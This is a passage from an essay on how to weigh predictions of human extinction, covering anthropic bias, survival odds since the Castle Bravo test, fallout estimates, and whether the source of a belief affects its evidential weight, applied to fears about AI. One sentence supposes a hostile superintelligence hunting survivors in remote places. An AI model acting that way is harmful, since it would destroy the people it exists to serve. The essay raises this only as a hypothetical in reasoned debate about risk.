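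Another reply is that survivors see a biased record. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so every such prediction that anyone can check has failed. In 2010 Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow". But this reply is weaker than it sounds, because survival can still be evidence about the risk. Leslie had earlier imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

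Humanity has survived for about seven decades since the Castle Bravo test. If the chance of extinction had been 50% in each decade, the chance of lasting this long would have been less than 1%. At 5% per decade it would have been 70%, and at 1% it would have been 93%. Survival is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but it hardly helps anyone choose between 1% and 5%, so it is weak evidence against the risks that most researchers have in mind.

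Torres has better evidence than humanity's survival. Scientists estimated the doses from worldwide fallout and found them far too small to kill everyone. The bias in the record doesn't affect this kind of finding, because people would still have been alive to read the result if scientists had found the opposite.

The most important reply is that a hostile superintelligence, unlike dust, might search for people in Antarctica. This answers the point about remote places if such a machine exists and is hostile, but it isn't evidence for either assumption. The history of fallout is still a reason to be careful about both, because respected scientists treated an unmeasured danger as close to certain.

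Experts have also underestimated physical effects, including the power of the Bravo bomb and the harm CFCs would do. But predictions that everyone would die have mostly looked weaker after closer study. These errors justify being less confident that AI would kill everyone, but they don't justify assuming that it is safe.

### Where a belief comes from

Explaining why people came to fear AI doesn't show whether they are right. Someone may believe in a danger because they read a novel or received a grant, and the danger may still be real. But the explanation can affect how much their belief counts as evidence. If researchers would have feared AI whether or not it was dangerous, for instance because donors paid them to, then their fear is very weak evidence that AI is dangerous, though their arguments would still need an answer.

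The same applies to people who dismiss a danger. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the Yale scientist Francis Black, who argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and that researchers should accept some risk. The biologists who later pressed for looser rules also wanted to get on with their experiments and keep up with foreign rivals. An outsider in 1977 would have had good reason to distrust them, but they turned out to be right about the safety of those experiments.
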